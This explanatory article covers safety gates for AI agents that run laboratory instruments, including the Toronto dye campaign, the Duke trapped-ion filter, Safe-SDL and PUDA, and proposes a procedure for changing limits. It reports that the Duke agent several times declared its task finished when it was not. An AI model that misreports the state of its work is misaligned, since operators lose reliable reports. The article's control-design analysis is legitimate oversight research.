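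The method needs a reliable thermometer and enough cooling. If a reaction gives off heat faster than the cooler can remove it, the temperature will pass 80 °C even with the heater off. The log must also show the setting the controller actually applied. For trapped ions, the check would have to run in the fast control hardware, because one of the Duke pulses lasted only 5 microseconds.

### Who has the final say

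*Safe-SDL* gives the final decision to a "Safety Kernel", a small trusted program between the agent and the equipment. The kernel logs the request, locks the equipment, simulates the action and tests the predicted path against the limits. If the path stays within them, the kernel lets the equipment act, then confirms that the result matches the request. In one example, an agent asks to add all of a catalyst at once. The simulation predicts a spike to about 300 °C, so the kernel blocks the action, and the agent instead plans to add the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes.

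This gate is still a proposal. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues, four of whom also worked on *Safe-SDL*, wrote that its hardware tests and safety statistics were pending. *Safe-SDL* also suggests giving an agent more freedom after many operations without an incident, typically hundreds. That may not be enough for dangerous work. An agent with a 1% chance of an incident in each operation would still complete 300 without one about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

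*PUDA* lets the agent choose the experiment but restricts it to commands that engineers have written and reviewed for each device. The software checks that each command exists and that its inputs have the right types and ranges. For example, an agent can dispense a thick liquid, weigh it, and adjust the next volume until the weight is right, but it can't rewrite the code that moves the pump while the experiment is running. Several laboratories have used the system, but *PUDA* reports no safety measurements from them, and its simulator is still only planned.

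Strickland and colleagues propose a schema-gated workflow. People and the agent can discuss an analysis freely, but nothing runs until software has validated the whole workflow, including the links between steps. This can catch errors that checking each step separately misses. For example, two steps may each be valid, but the first produces concentrations in micromoles per litre and the second expects millimoles per litre.

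Strickland and colleagues haven't tested their design yet. They did compare 20 existing systems, using language models to score each on five-point scales for flexibility and determinism, and found none that scored highly on both. The scales partly explain this trade-off, because a system could hardly earn the top score on both. The top score for flexibility describes agents that act with minimal structural constraint, while the top score for determinism requires an explicit workflow that software has checked in advance.

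| System | What makes the final decision | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Toronto campaign | Software checks against the approved limits | One physical campaign on one instrument |
| Duke filter | Simulation and device limits, or a person for sensitive actions | Ion experiments at Duke and tests on control hardware at the University of Maryland |
| *Safe-SDL* | The Safety Kernel | Proposal |
| *PUDA* | Reviewed device commands, with human approval for risky ones | Used in several laboratories, without safety measurements |
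| Schema-gated workflow | A check of the whole workflow | Proposal |

None of these designs lets the agent's own model approve its actions, but anyone who can edit the limits can override the software that enforces them. In Toronto, anyone who could write to the campaign record could do this. At Duke, the operator who writes the device configuration can do it, and under *PUDA*, the engineers who review the device commands can.

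### Permitted, safe or good science?

When a gate allows an action, a researcher might take this to mean that the action is permitted, that it is safe for the equipment or the chemistry, or that it makes scientific sense. Most gates check only one or two of these. The software in *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (2026) checks the type, unit and range of every argument before an instrument acts, but the paper calls the result "bounded execution at the tool boundary, not safety".

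| Question | Dye campaign | Trapped-ion system |
|---|---|---|
| Is it permitted? | Software compares the request with the approved limits | The filter requires a valid token |
| Is it safe for the equipment? | A list of approved methods, plus the instrument's interlocks | Simulation, device limits and human approval |
| Is it chemically safe? | No software check; people designed and prepared the plate | The agent can't use the oxygen valve or the oven |
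| Is it good science? | The researcher approves the objective, and chemists review the results | The agent and the operator judge the results |

Liu and colleagues describe their checks as operational rather than chemical. The software can check whether a well is on the approved list, but not whether its contents are hazardous. They suggest adding a separate hazard assessment before anyone approves a campaign. That assessment would matter more if the agent could also mix chemicals, which it couldn't do in Toronto.

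The Duke experiment shows how an agent can make scientific mistakes while staying within safe limits. The agent was trying to reduce magnetic noise from the power lines, which limited how long an ion could hold a quantum state. It assumed that the signal would fade smoothly, but the noise made the signal collapse and then recover. The agent also kept adjusting two settings after this had stopped helping, and more than once declared the job finished. Every script could have passed the filter, because the mistakes were in how the agent interpreted the results and chose its methods.

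The operator had to redirect the agent several times before it found a correction that worked. When Wang and colleagues later asked the model about most of the same problems separately, it answered correctly. It seems to have had the knowledge it needed but failed to notice when its approach was no longer working. Limiting the number of attempts could at least prompt a review, though someone would still have to recognise the better approach.

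*El Agente Gráfico* (2026), which describes software for running scientific agents, makes a similar distinction. Software can check that data have the declared structure and that the agent followed the declared procedure, but judging whether the evidence answers the research question requires knowledge of the field and of the evidence itself. In the dye campaign, three organic chemists reviewed the agent's identification of the product, and the team then made a pure sample of the dye to confirm it.

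The three questions also help decide which limits can be fixed in advance. A maximum voltage depends on the equipment and may stay the same for years, while the number of injections depends on the task and may change within the day. Which result deserves a closer look often can't be judged until the results are in.

### A procedure for changing limits

Locking the campaign record would have prevented Toronto's direct edit, but the researcher had a reasonable request and no approved way to make it. A laboratory needs a procedure that is nearly as quick as editing the database:

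1. *Request.* The researcher or the agent proposes a new limit. The old one stays in force, and the agent can keep working within it.
2. *Reason.* The proposer explains what has changed and which results they have already seen.
3. *Difference.* Software, not the agent, compares the old and new limits and calculates what the change would allow.
4. *Approval.* The person responsible for that kind of limit accepts or refuses the change. The agent can't approve it.
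5. *New version.* The software saves the new limits beside the old ones, records the approval and tells the gate which version to use.

For the dye campaign, the request might have looked like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | Measure all 28 wells and raise the limit from 20 injections to 30 |
| Reason | The researcher wants results for the whole plate |
| What changes | Up to ten more injections; the agent may no longer skip wells |
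| What stays the same | The method, injection volume, allowed wells and measure of success |
| Current position | 12 wells measured before the campaign and 16 left for it |
| Extra cost | Up to 2.5 hours of instrument time, at 15 minutes per injection |
| Approver | The researcher responsible for the campaign |
| Version | 2, replacing version 1 |

The current position might have led the researcher to keep the limit at 20, or to base it on the number of repeats she wanted. The form also shows that she is changing two things, the budget and the agent's freedom to skip wells.

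Different changes need different approvers. The researcher can decide to use more of her own samples, but whoever is responsible for the apparatus should approve a higher voltage, and a new reagent needs a hazard assessment. Zhang and colleagues propose marking irreversible operations so that the software can require a higher level of approval for them or forbid automatic retries.

Some limits shouldn't change during a campaign. The Toronto agent's instructions required it to keep to one instrument method, because peak sizes and timings are comparable only within the same method. A researcher who wants a different method should start a new campaign rather than amend the old one. *PUDA* has a similar rule for the code that operates a device. An agent may help improve the code, but people have to review and validate the new version and restart the service before anyone uses it in an experiment.

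The gate must carry the count of past actions into the new version. If L is the new limit and u the number of injections already used, the remaining budget is

r = max(0, L − u)

If the agent has used eight injections when the limit rises from 20 to 30, it has 22 left. A program that started a new budget would allow 30 more, for a total of 38. If the researcher instead cuts the limit to six, the remaining budget is zero and the gate blocks every further injection.

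When the limits change, a laboratory gate should also recheck queued requests before running them, because an injection approved under version 1 of the limits may break a rule in version 2. *CyberNeuro* (2026), a system for analysing brain scans and clinical data, similarly sends every revised action back to its validator before running it.

The Duke filter stores its approval of each script that passes so that it doesn't have to simulate identical scripts again. But if the operator tightens a limit, an old script can still run under its stored approval until the operator cancels that approval by hand. Wang and colleagues accept this because repeating every simulation after each change would slow down routine tuning. A filter that kept the list of operations from each simulation could avoid the problem by checking the old list against the new limits, which would take less computation than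 repeating the simulation.

Tightening a limit should be easier than loosening it, for the same reason that stopping an instrument should be easier than starting one. Any member of the project could lower a budget or remove a well at once, but raising the budget or restoring the well would need the usual approval. To prevent another direct edit, the gate should reject any version of the limits that has no matching approval in a log the agent can't alter.

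Approval may take hours if the researcher is asleep or travelling. If the agent had requested a larger budget at the start of the longest gap in the dye campaign, it might have waited almost eight and a half hours for an answer. Meanwhile, it could have continued with the wells and injections it already had permission to use.
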